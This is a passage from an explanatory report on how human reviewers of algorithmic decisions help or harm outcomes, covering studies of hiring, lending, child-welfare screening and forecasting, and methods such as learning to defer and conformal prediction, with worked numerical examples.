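At an accuracy of 85%, reviewers must be 5.7 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 95%, they must be 19 times as likely. The same reviewers would therefore improve a poor system and damage a good one:

| System's accuracy | Errors corrected | Errors added | Right decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
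| 70% | 80 | 49 | 731 of 1,000 |
| 85% | 40 | 60 | 830 of 1,000 |
| 95% | 13 | 67 | 896 of 1,000 |

Some errors cost more than others, so overrides that add errors can still save money. The lender in the earlier examples loses £5,400 on a default and earns £600 on a repaid loan. Suppose an officer refuses 100 people the system would have approved, and is right about 40 of them. The 40 correct refusals save £216,000 and the 60 wrong ones cost £36,000, so the lender is £180,000 better off despite making 20 more errors. If the officer instead approves 100 people the system would have refused, and is again right about 40, the lender loses £300,000. To break even, the officer needs to be right one time in ten when refusing people the system would approve, and nine times in ten when approving people it would refuse.

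### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

To find out whether reviewers help, researchers compare the decisions of people alone, a system alone, and people who see the system's output. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with *Hedges' g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

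An organisation that must have a person decide, perhaps for legal reasons, can expect a system's advice to help that person on average. The second figure is the relevant one if the organisation could let the system decide alone.

The loss came from decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. On these, people with AI fell short of the better performer by 0.27. On tasks where people created something, such as a text, people with AI beat the better performer by 0.19, but there were so few of these experiments that the true difference could be zero.

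The results also depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI alone beat the people, the combination did worse than the AI, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly by themselves and 90% with the AI. They spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews by themselves and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%.

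People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 bird pictures. On the reviews, they made four more harmful changes than helpful ones per 100. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the results differed because people were better at telling when it was wrong about the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

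The baseline in these comparisons is slightly too demanding, because researchers pick the better performer after seeing the results, and the higher of two noisy averages tends to be too high. If people and AI were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, the higher one would overstate the truth by about 0.08. That could explain part of the overall loss of 0.23, but only a small part of a loss of 0.54. To match the baseline, an organisation would also have to know in advance whether its system or its staff perform better, and many don't.

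In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the results. This gave 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (by 0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage as a "sanity check". They left out experiments with simple predictive models, so the results are weak evidence about credit scores, but they do suggest that the problem extends to newer kinds of AI.

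### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Most of these experiments took place outside real organisations, with participants who had little to gain or lose. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied real hiring decisions at 15 firms that filled simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

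The test helped predict how long employees would stay. Employees hired after a firm introduced it stayed substantially longer than those hired before, other things being equal. Among employees who had left, those rated green had stayed an average of 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These are large differences in a job where the typical employee stayed 99 days and spent the first few weeks in paid training.

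Hoffman and colleagues counted an *exception* whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with employees who left sooner, even when compared with managers who had similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have ended up with better employees. Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that managers were trading long service for higher productivity, though they had data on output per hour for only about a quarter of those hired.

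The data don't include job offers, which weakens the finding. If a green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception the manager chose to make. Firms in places with plenty of other jobs might lose their best applicants and also lose employees quickly, which would produce the same pattern. Hoffman and colleagues tried to rule this out statistically, but the study didn't randomly assign some managers more freedom than others. The result is also an average. Some exceptions were probably excellent, but the managers who made the most exceptions didn't choose well enough to make up for the bad ones.

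### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

An employer or bank might also want reviewers to stop a system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much borrowed money to return, as a stand-in for a loan.

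The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men. Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had the fair version and some had the generic one. The researchers warned those with the generic version that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. All the professionals were paid according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

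The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

The advice had a small influence, but it was enough to change whom the professionals chose. They somewhat favoured women without AI, favoured neither sex with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI.

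The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, since the generic AI still influenced the professionals' choices even though they had a warning. Gaudeul and colleagues also say that people followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. Their data support this less clearly, because people's own preferences influenced their choices about as much with no AI as with either AI.

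Gaudeul and colleagues call the low rate of agreement *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a system's output when it is better than one's own judgement. The aversion looks less foolish given that the professionals seem to have chosen among the same 528 people whose results were used to train the models. The advice was therefore probably better than any an employer could get about new applicants.

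### Recruiters who stop checking

In an experiment with 181 recruiters, Dell'Acqua (2022) found that those with a higher-quality AI put less effort into reading CVs and judged applicants less accurately than those with a lower-quality one. He called this "falling asleep at the wheel". According to Kaya and Bogers, experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with the higher-quality one.

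The table at the start of the section assumes that reviewers are equally alert whatever system they use. If a good system makes them less alert, they will miss more of its errors, but they can still make better decisions overall. A reviewer who accepts everything from a system with 95% accuracy gets 950 of 1,000 decisions right, compared with 896 for the more active reviewers in the table. But the organisation is then paying for a review that adds nothing, and it may believe that somebody is catching the 50 errors.

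People can also follow a system's biases much more closely than the professionals in Italy and Germany did. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave people advice on job applicants from a simulated AI that favoured certain racial groups. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, reports that people with such advice chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, while people without AI chose from all groups at equal rates. The 90% is the highest figure, so it overstates the typical influence. The candidates also had similar qualifications, so people had little else to base their choices on. When two applicants look equally good, even weak advice can determine who is chosen, and over hundreds of such decisions it will favour the same groups each time.

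### Fairer lists at Jobindex

Recruiters at Jobindex, the Danish job portal, appear to have reduced a system's bias. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. The table shows their version of the impact ratio, in which 1 means equal selection rates for women and men.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
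| Recruiters alone | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the AI's recommendations | 0.85 |

The first row is hypothetical, because Jobindex never contacted candidates without a recruiter. The candidates recruiters picked from the AI's list had a ratio of 0.79, and those they found afterwards in their own searches had a ratio of 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the recommendations made the later searches fairer.

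There is a simpler possibility. Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, and did so for 37,070 of the 58,765 vacancies. Kaya and Bogers report that the AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for these vacancies and 0.70 for all vacancies together, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. So the vacancies where recruiters used the AI already had more equal lists, by about 0.03, before any recruiter did anything. That is most of the 0.04 between the second and third rows. (The paper's text gives this gap as 0.063, but the averages it reports differ by 0.041.)

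The difference between the AI and the recruiters is larger and harder to explain in this way. Even among candidates from the AI's own list, the recruiters' choices were more balanced than its top recommendations, although Jobindex hid names, photos and gender in the search results. But the ratios compare the people selected with everyone whose CV was online that month, whether or not they were qualified for the job. The study also has no hiring data, so it can't show whether the more balanced lists led to better or fairer hiring.

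### Lenders and forecasters

A loan officer's overrides can improve lending results when she has information that the model lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine + Man*, tested this on a platform for companies that sell to other businesses on credit. They randomly gave some lenders a slider for adjusting the model's assessment of a customer. Those lenders later had better credit results, which suggests that their adjustments added real information.

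In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report a randomised experiment in car lending in which loans underwritten by an algorithm made 10.2% more profit than those from the human process and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The algorithm's advantage was larger for complex loans and where the underwriters' interests conflicted with the lender's.

The two experiments' results are compatible. Jansen and co-authors compared an algorithm with human underwriting, while Costello and co-authors compared a model with the same model plus human adjustments. A lender's model could outperform its officers even if the officers can improve the model in certain cases. Companies that sell on credit may also deal with the same customers for years and hear about their troubles early. An underwriter who sees a car buyer's application once has less chance to learn anything that isn't on the form.

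The calculation is slightly different for managers who adjust forecasts, because an adjustment can be partly right. If the forecast is 1,000 units and the company sells 1,100, any adjusted figure between 1,000 and 1,200 is closer to actual sales. An adjustment in the right direction therefore improves the forecast unless it is at least twice the forecast's error, while any adjustment in the wrong direction makes the forecast worse.

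In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Large adjustments helped most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. A planner who changes a forecast by 40% usually has a reason, such as a promotion next month, but one who changes it by 2% may just be tinkering. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests wishful thinking. These forecasts came from much older software, so a company would need to check its own adjustments before assuming the same pattern holds.

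### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. They need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating the cases with the highest predicted risk that a child will end up in care.

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros for data such as a family's past contacts with welfare services, so some workers had seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared how workers had responded to right and wrong ones. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

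The workers could do this because they didn't depend on the score. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* stresses that this gave them correct information where the tool's was wrong. The errors were mostly small, so the workers weren't just rejecting absurd scores.

The result is good evidence against automation bias, at least at this hotline, but weaker evidence that the workers improved decisions overall. As in the opening example, reviewers can be much more likely to reject wrong recommendations than right ones and still add more errors than they correct. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so whether a worker's decision matched it doesn't establish whether the worker was right about the child.

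### Which advice do officials follow?

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert. Dutch participants imagined being on a school board that had to let one of three teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a comment from an HR officer and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst comment, so participants had to choose which to believe. Some were told that the score came from an algorithm, and the rest were told that it came from consultants.

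In two experiments with 1,509 members of the public, 11.1% followed the algorithm's score and 10.5% followed the consultants'. In a third, with 1,345 civil servants, 4.8% followed the algorithm and 8.6% the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, which they defined as trusting an algorithm more than a human. This comparison can't show whether people trusted either source the right amount. Someone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy had a good reason to trust the score more than a single comment, so ignoring the score might have been a mistake.

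The researchers also looked for *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. In the second experiment, 12.3% of participants followed the score when the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when that teacher had a typical Dutch surname. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 8 percentage points, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9% and 6.2%). Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%.

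The civil servants showed the reverse pattern, with 5.0% following a low score for the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.3% following one for the teacher with the Dutch surname. They took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials, guided partly by an algorithm that used nationality, had falsely accused thousands of families of fraud. Many of the families were of Moroccan or Turkish origin. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

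Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That seems likely, but it is hard to be sure without a survey of civil servants from before the scandal. People may also choose more carefully in a survey than on a busy day at work.

Evidence from real courts is more worrying. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's (2018) study of Kentucky, where from 2011 judges had to consider risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Releases rose at first, but the increase nearly disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

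### Why do the results conflict?

Differences in what the reviewers knew explain much of the disagreement. The hotline workers had the caller's account and the family's records, and lenders who sell on credit may have known their customers. The managers in Hoffman's study had interviews and CVs, but Sackett's team found that unstructured interviews predict performance poorly. Information helps only if it predicts the outcome and is missing from the system. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of a missed payment may be counting it twice, since the model has already lowered the applicant's score for it.

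The system's accuracy also matters, but only relative to the reviewers' accuracy. This explains why the same people can improve decisions about birds and worsen decisions about hotel reviews. It could also explain why algorithm aversion and automation bias are both so common. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks such as flying a plane or diagnosing a patient, where a person could in principle check the answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Any system that makes such forecasts is sometimes wrong, and people who have seen a system make a mistake tend to trust it less, even if they make mistakes more often themselves.

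People might learn to override predictions better if they saw the results, but many never do. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in Gaudeul's experiment complained about the lack of feedback and asked for guidance on when to override. In lending, feedback is also one-sided because lenders only see whether the applicants they approve repay (the selective labels problem). An officer could spend years wrongly refusing applicants the system would have approved and never find out that they would have repaid.

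Reviewers may also have reasons to prefer a worse decision. A manager may like applicants who resemble him, and a sales team may want a high forecast so that the warehouse doesn't run out of stock. The advisers at Poland's employment service had an incentive to follow the algorithm, because overriding it could get them into trouble. In Gaudeul's interviews, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Money alone doesn't solve the problem, since the professionals in that experiment mostly didn't follow the AI even though they stood to earn more by doing so.

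Finally, the studies measure different things. Hoffman and colleagues measured how long employees stayed, Kaya and Bogers measured the balance between men and women, and De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether workers followed a faulty score. A reviewer can do well on one measure and badly on another. In Flint, the mayor wanted crews to check every pipe, so a low hit rate wasn't a failure by that standard. When a recruiter replaces some of the AI's candidates to balance a list, the average quality of the candidates might rise, fall or stay the same. At Jobindex, vacancies with more balanced lists had a very slightly higher share of positive replies from candidates, so balance didn't seem to reduce interest in the jobs.

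## How should the review of individual cases be designed?

A loan officer can help a lending model in several ways. She can take over an application the developers never planned for, such as one with income records from abroad. She can notice that an income is missing a digit. Or she can combine the score with what she knows about the applicant and decide better than either she or the model would alone. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call these handover, error detection and synergy, and consider synergy the most demanding. A lender should decide which of these it wants before choosing which applications the officer sees and what she may change.

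### Sending a person the uncertain cases

C. K. Chow published the classic rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1 and sending a case to a person always costs $c$. If the model gives a probability $p$ that the outcome will happen, deciding "yes" costs $1-p$ on average and deciding "no" costs $p$. Sending the case to a person is cheapest when both exceed $c$, which happens when

$$c \le p \le 1-c.$$

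*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$. The system then decides every case with a predicted probability below 20% or above 80%, and a person decides the rest.

Chow's rule needs some changes for a lender, whose errors don't all cost the same. Suppose a review costs £30 in staff time, and the officer approves 90% of the applicants who would repay but also 50% of those who would default. With £600 earned on a repaid loan and £5,400 lost on a default, approving everyone with a default risk of $p$ earns $600 - 6000p$ per applicant, and refusing them earns nothing. Sending them to the officer earns

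$$0.9\times600(1-p) - 0.5\times5400p - 30 = 510 - 3240p.$$

Review is the most profitable choice when $p$ is between about 3.3% and 15.7%. At 10%, where the lender would otherwise break even, review earns £186 per applicant. But if the officer approved 70% of good and bad applicants alike, no case would be worth her time. The lender therefore can't set these limits without measuring how well its officers tell good applicants from bad ones.

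The probabilities also have to be roughly right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites a finding by Fumera and co-authors that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are significantly wrong.

### Confident mistakes and weak reviewers

A rule based on confidence will miss some errors however well the lender sets it. If somebody types an extra digit into an applicant's income, the model may give him a default risk of 1%, and the system approves him. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish *novel* cases like this one, which resemble little or nothing in the training data, from *ambiguous* cases, in which the available facts fit either outcome. The score reveals ambiguity but may not reveal novelty, so the lender needs a separate check for unusual or contradictory facts. The EDPS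 suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with the income an applicant declared.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a common way to choose how many cases to refer, the error-reject curve, which shows how the model's error rate falls as it passes on more cases. The curve leaves out the errors that reviewers make on the cases they receive. In this invented example, a lender refers every application on which the model's confidence is below 80%:

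| Application | Model's confidence | Model right | Officer right | Better decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, long credit history | 95% | 95% | 90% | Model |
| Self-employed | 70% | 70% | 80% | Officer |
| Thin credit file | 60% | 60% | 55% | Model |
| Employer closed last week | 95% | 65% | 85% | Officer |

Under the rule, the officer reviews applicants with little credit history, whom she judges less accurately than the model does, but not applicants whose employer has just closed.

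*Learning to defer* is meant to solve this problem by taking the reviewer's errors into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, train a model to minimise

$$\sum_{i\in K} L(y_i, a_i) + \sum_{i\in R} L(y_i, b_i)$$

where $K$ is the set of cases that the system keeps and $R$ the set that it refers to a person. For each case $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome, $a_i$ the model's prediction and $b_i$ the person's, and $L$ is the penalty for an error. They give the example of a rare melanoma that a model often misses and a doctor misses even more often. The model should then decide despite its uncertainty. If reviewers are biased against some group, the system should likewise send them fewer of that group's cases. The method improved accuracy, fairness or both in their tests, but those used partly artificial data with simulated decision-makers.

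When all errors cost the same, the best rule is simple. According to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the system should defer when

$$\max_y P(Y=y\mid x) \le P(M=Y\mid x),$$

that is, when the model's chance of being right about a case with facts $x$ is no higher than the reviewer's ($Y$ is the outcome and $M$ the reviewer's decision). If a review has a cost, the lender subtracts it from the right-hand side. For self-employed applicants, 70% is below 80%, so the officer decides unless a review costs more than a tenth of an error. Mozannar and Sontag also recommend training the model and the deferral rule together. A simple model that can't fit every kind of applicant may then specialise in those whom officers judge badly.

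The data is hard to get. The lender needs past cases with the facts, the officer's own decision and the outcome, but it has no outcomes for the people it refused. Newer methods address some of these gaps. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites work on missing reviewer decisions and on controlling how many cases each reviewer gets. A small lender could start with a handful of groups like those in the table. Even then, it would need roughly 300 decisions each from the model and the officer to reliably tell a rate of 80% from one of 70%.

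### Why not trust whoever is more confident?

A lender without such data might let the model and the officer each give a probability and follow the more confident of the two. This can go wrong even if both are perfectly calibrated, as in this example with 120 cases:

| Cases | Model's probability | Officer's probability | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
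| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 4 |

Of the 100 borrowers to whom the model gave a 90% chance of default, 90 defaulted, and of the 20 to whom it gave a 20% chance, four did. The officer's estimates had the same results. Each alone made 14 errors. Following the more confident one would have led to 24, because the more confident one was wrong whenever they disagreed. Averaging the two probabilities would also have led to 24.

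Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this problem is general. Any fixed rule that combines two parties' calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it practically always follows the same one. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and a particular rule may work well in a particular office. But the lender can't tell from the two sets of probabilities alone. It also needs records of how often each party was right when they disagreed.

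The theorem's guarantee allows one exception, which is to override when a calibrated party is certain, not just 95% sure. A reviewer can therefore safely correct obvious errors, such as a default that belongs to another person with the same name.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction selects uncertain cases in another way. It gives a set of possible outcomes for each case, with a promise that the sets will contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain the usual procedure. A city could apply it to restaurant inspections by taking $n$ past inspections that it didn't use in training and calculating for each

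$$s_i = 1 - \hat p(\text{actual result}),$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the model gave to what the inspector found. The city sorts these numbers and takes the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as its cutoff $q$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate it will accept. A new restaurant's set contains every result for which $1-\hat p \le q$.

With 99 past inspections and an error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest number. If that number is 0.65, the set contains every result with a probability of at least 35%. A restaurant with an 80% chance of failing gets the set "fail". One with a 45% chance of failing gets "pass or fail", and the city refers the case to a person.

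The sets will contain the true result at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new cases resemble the past ones. Hullman and colleagues stress that this rate isn't guaranteed for an individual case or type of case. It could be 95% for restaurant chains and 60% for food trucks. The automatic decisions can also be wrong more than 10% of the time. If 40% of restaurants get "pass or fail", those sets can't be wrong, so all the errors are among the other 60%, which the system decides alone. If 10% of all sets are wrong, the system is wrong about one in six of the restaurants it decides.

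For yes-or-no decisions, a calibrated probability is usually more useful to a reviewer than a prediction set, which doesn't show which result is more likely. Sets make more sense when there are many options. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people identified objects, emotions and types of name from 10 or 20 options. People who saw conformal sets, which were longer when the model was less certain, were more accurate than people who always saw the model's top three options, but they weren't always faster than people without help.

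Even accurate prediction sets may help some groups more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that prediction sets could lead to unequal decisions across groups. Making the sets equally reliable for each group increased the inequality, while making them equally long reduced it.

### How much time does a case get?

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a day and refers 120 of them for review. At six minutes each, the reviews take 12 hours, or six hours a day for each of two officers. If the lender spreads the same 12 hours over all 1,000 applications, each gets 43 seconds. That is enough time to check that the name matches the documents, but not to check whether a business's accounts support its stated income.

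People who have to check everything may also find the work discouraging. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave university staff and other experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors they knew the AI tended to make, or to make sure that borderline answers got fair marks. The workshops collected opinions and did not test whether these approaches caught more errors.

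Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, assume that reviewers have a fixed total amount of time. For each case they estimate how much more error to expect from people, given the time available, than from the algorithm. The algorithm decides the cases where this difference is largest. They tested this on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose a complication of diabetes. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm 4%, but dividing the photographs between them could lower this to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs, so doctors' time could go to the harder ones, and part of the gain came from having several doctors look at those. Extra time may help a loan officer less, because she can't learn from an application which borrowers will lose their jobs next year.

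When more cases arrive than reviewers can handle, the lender could rank them by how much a review is worth instead of shortening every review. If referrals rise from 120 to 180 a day, reviewing them all leaves only four minutes for each. With the earlier figures, a review adds £186 at a default risk of 10%, £48 at 5% and £24 at 15%, so officers should start with cases near the threshold and let the system decide the ones they can't reach.

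The lender should also reserve perhaps 20 of the 120 places for applications chosen at random from the 900 it wouldn't refer each day. If 2% of those 900 contain a serious error, there are about 18 such errors a day, and the officers will see about eight a month. Reviewing so few is far from enough to protect applicants directly, but it may reveal a kind of mistake that developers can fix for everyone.

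### What should the reviewer see, and when?

A reviewer who sees the system's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. The radiologists, even experienced ones, were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The EDPS suggests asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the system's, if the work isn't urgent. The organisation can also use these records to compare the reviewers' decisions with the system's.

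Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's suggestion is one of several prompts that make them think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such prompts reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than simple explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The prompts also take time, so they suit the 120 referred applications better than all 1,000.

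More recent evidence suggests that choosing the right cases for people to review matters more than showing them a prediction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put less effort into a case when they saw a confident prediction. But they also gave predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the rest along with its predictions. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the predictions added very little. Unlike loan officers and recruiters, though, fact-checkers can look up the answer.

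The result is consistent with *Why not both?* (2023), which found that AI helped people mainly when they were unsure and the model was highly confident. A lender that refers only the applications on which its model has low confidence gives its officers the cases where the model can help them least. An officer should therefore record how sure she is of each decision, so that the lender can later check whether she is right more often when she is more sure.

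A display of uncertainty should at least show whether a score is well supported or a guess. If 184 of 2,300 similar borrowers defaulted, the risk is fairly certain to be close to 8%. If one of 14 did, the estimate is 7%, but the true risk could be from about 1% to 31%. An officer who sees only the percentages would treat the two cases alike.

Showing reviewers explanations for an AI's recommendations can lead them to accept wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on three datasets in which people had help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI improved their decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

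Explanations that make reviewers accept more recommendations, right and wrong alike, can increase the number of right decisions even though reviewers catch fewer errors. Suppose a system is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers accept 70% of both its right and its wrong recommendations. Explanations raise both rates to 80%. The number of right decisions increases from 640 to 710, but reviewers now catch 30 of the 150 errors instead of 45. Without reviewers, the organisation would have made 850 right decisions, and if it keeps them to catch errors, the explanations have made them worse at it.

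Simple explanations can be particularly harmful when the advice is wrong. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients and were significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The EDPS also cites research suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, so an organisation has to test its own. The test should include wrong recommendations, because if every recommendation is right, greater agreement will always look like an improvement.

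### What may the reviewer change?

An officer who finds a wrong fact should usually correct it and rerun the model instead of guessing how much the score should change. If she has information the model lacks, she has to judge its importance herself, but first she needs to know which facts the model already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people treat AI advice as independent of their own information although both rest on the same evidence.

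Suppose an applicant's default risk would be 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, if he hadn't missed a payment last year. The missed payment triples the odds to 3 to 19. The model already uses it as an input, so it puts his risk at 14%. If a loan officer reads about the missed payment and triples the odds again, she counts it twice and arrives at 9 to 19, or 32%. A list of the model's inputs next to the score would help her avoid this mistake.

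Free discretion is the simplest rule for overrides, but it did badly among the managers who overruled a hiring test. Requiring a recorded reason would let an employer or lender find out which overrides help. These figures are invented:

| Reason for the override | Overrides | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document shows a fact the model lacks | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| A specific reason without a document | 30 | 15 | 15 |
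| A general impression | 50 | 10 | 40 |

When reviewers can override freely, they add 18 errors overall. If the lender allows only overrides supported by a document, they remove 12. But the lender then loses the 25 other correct overrides, which may include the most valuable ones. There is little direct evidence on how strict the limits should be. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County still rejected faulty scores when they needed a supervisor's approval, but the case of the job advisers in Poland shows how easily an approval requirement can turn into a ban.

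A reason box can discourage overrides because it takes effort to fill in. The organisation can reduce this problem by asking for a short reason when reviewers agree with the system, too. It can also set different rules for overrides that approve an applicant and overrides that refuse one. A lender, for example, loses far more money from a wrong approval than from a wrong refusal, so stricter rules for approvals protect its profits. Those rules don't protect good applicants from being wrongly refused, so when an officer overrides the system to refuse a loan because of a new fact, the lender should let the applicant respond to it.

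For difficult cases, the reviewer could ask for a second opinion. The EDPS distinguishes between a second person who checks the first one's decision and one who decides without knowing it. If two reviewers each independently miss 30% of errors, only 9% get past both. But if the second misses 70% of the errors that got past the first, because the same document misled them both, 21% remain. Hiding the first decision should make their mistakes more independent, although it can't help if both read the same false document. Second opinions would take another 12 hours for all 120 cases, or two hours for 20 disputed ones.

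### Training, feedback and blame

The EDPS recommends showing reviewers examples of the system's failures during training, and says research has found that this can reduce automation bias. A lender could train loan officers on ten real files in which the model was badly wrong, mixed with others in which it was right. If every example contained an error, officers might learn only to distrust the system.

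Reviewers' attention can fade when errors are rare. Airports address this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A lender could do the same with fictional applications containing planted errors, as long as it removes them before paying out any money. A loan officer who catches 28 of 40 planted errors has a catch rate of 70%, but with so few tests the true rate could be from about 55% to 82%. The rate also applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

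Planted errors give feedback within minutes, whereas a loan may take two years to default. When real outcomes arrive, officers should see them in groups, because one default is almost no evidence about an officer's judgement. Hullman and colleagues point out that a good decision can have a bad result, as when a doctor correctly identifies the most likely diagnosis but the patient has a different one. An officer who approves 50 people, each with an 8% risk of default, should expect four defaults, but she has a one in ten chance of seeing seven or more.

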